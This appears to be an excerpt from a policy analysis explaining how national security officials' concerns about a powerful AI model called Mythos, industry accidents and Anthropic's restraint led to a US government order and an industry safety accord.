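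National security officials' concerns best explain the form of the response. The order dealt with hacking, kept its test secret and put the NSA in charge of choosing models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines. Parts of the government had worried about cyber and biological threats for years. These officials also had uses for early access that had little to do with safety, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos in offensive cyber operations. However, the officials lost the argument on 21 May, and no public account explains what changed Trump's mind over the next 12 days. Their concerns are also hard to separate from Mythos's abilities, because they were reacting to them.

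The June order therefore most likely came about because Mythos gave security-minded officials a reason to act, and they eventually prevailed over Trump's friends in the technology industry. The accord needs a slightly different explanation because it covers alignment and has companies monitor themselves during training. The companies' own accidents and Amodei's essay probably did more to put those subjects on the agenda.

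If so, the safety movement may have had its influence mainly through the companies. Anthropic publicized the danger of Mythos and restricted access to the model before any law required it to. A developer without safety-minded staff might have released a similar model with less warning, and officials would have learned of the danger from an attack. Critics of the labs can answer that Anthropic created the danger by building the model.
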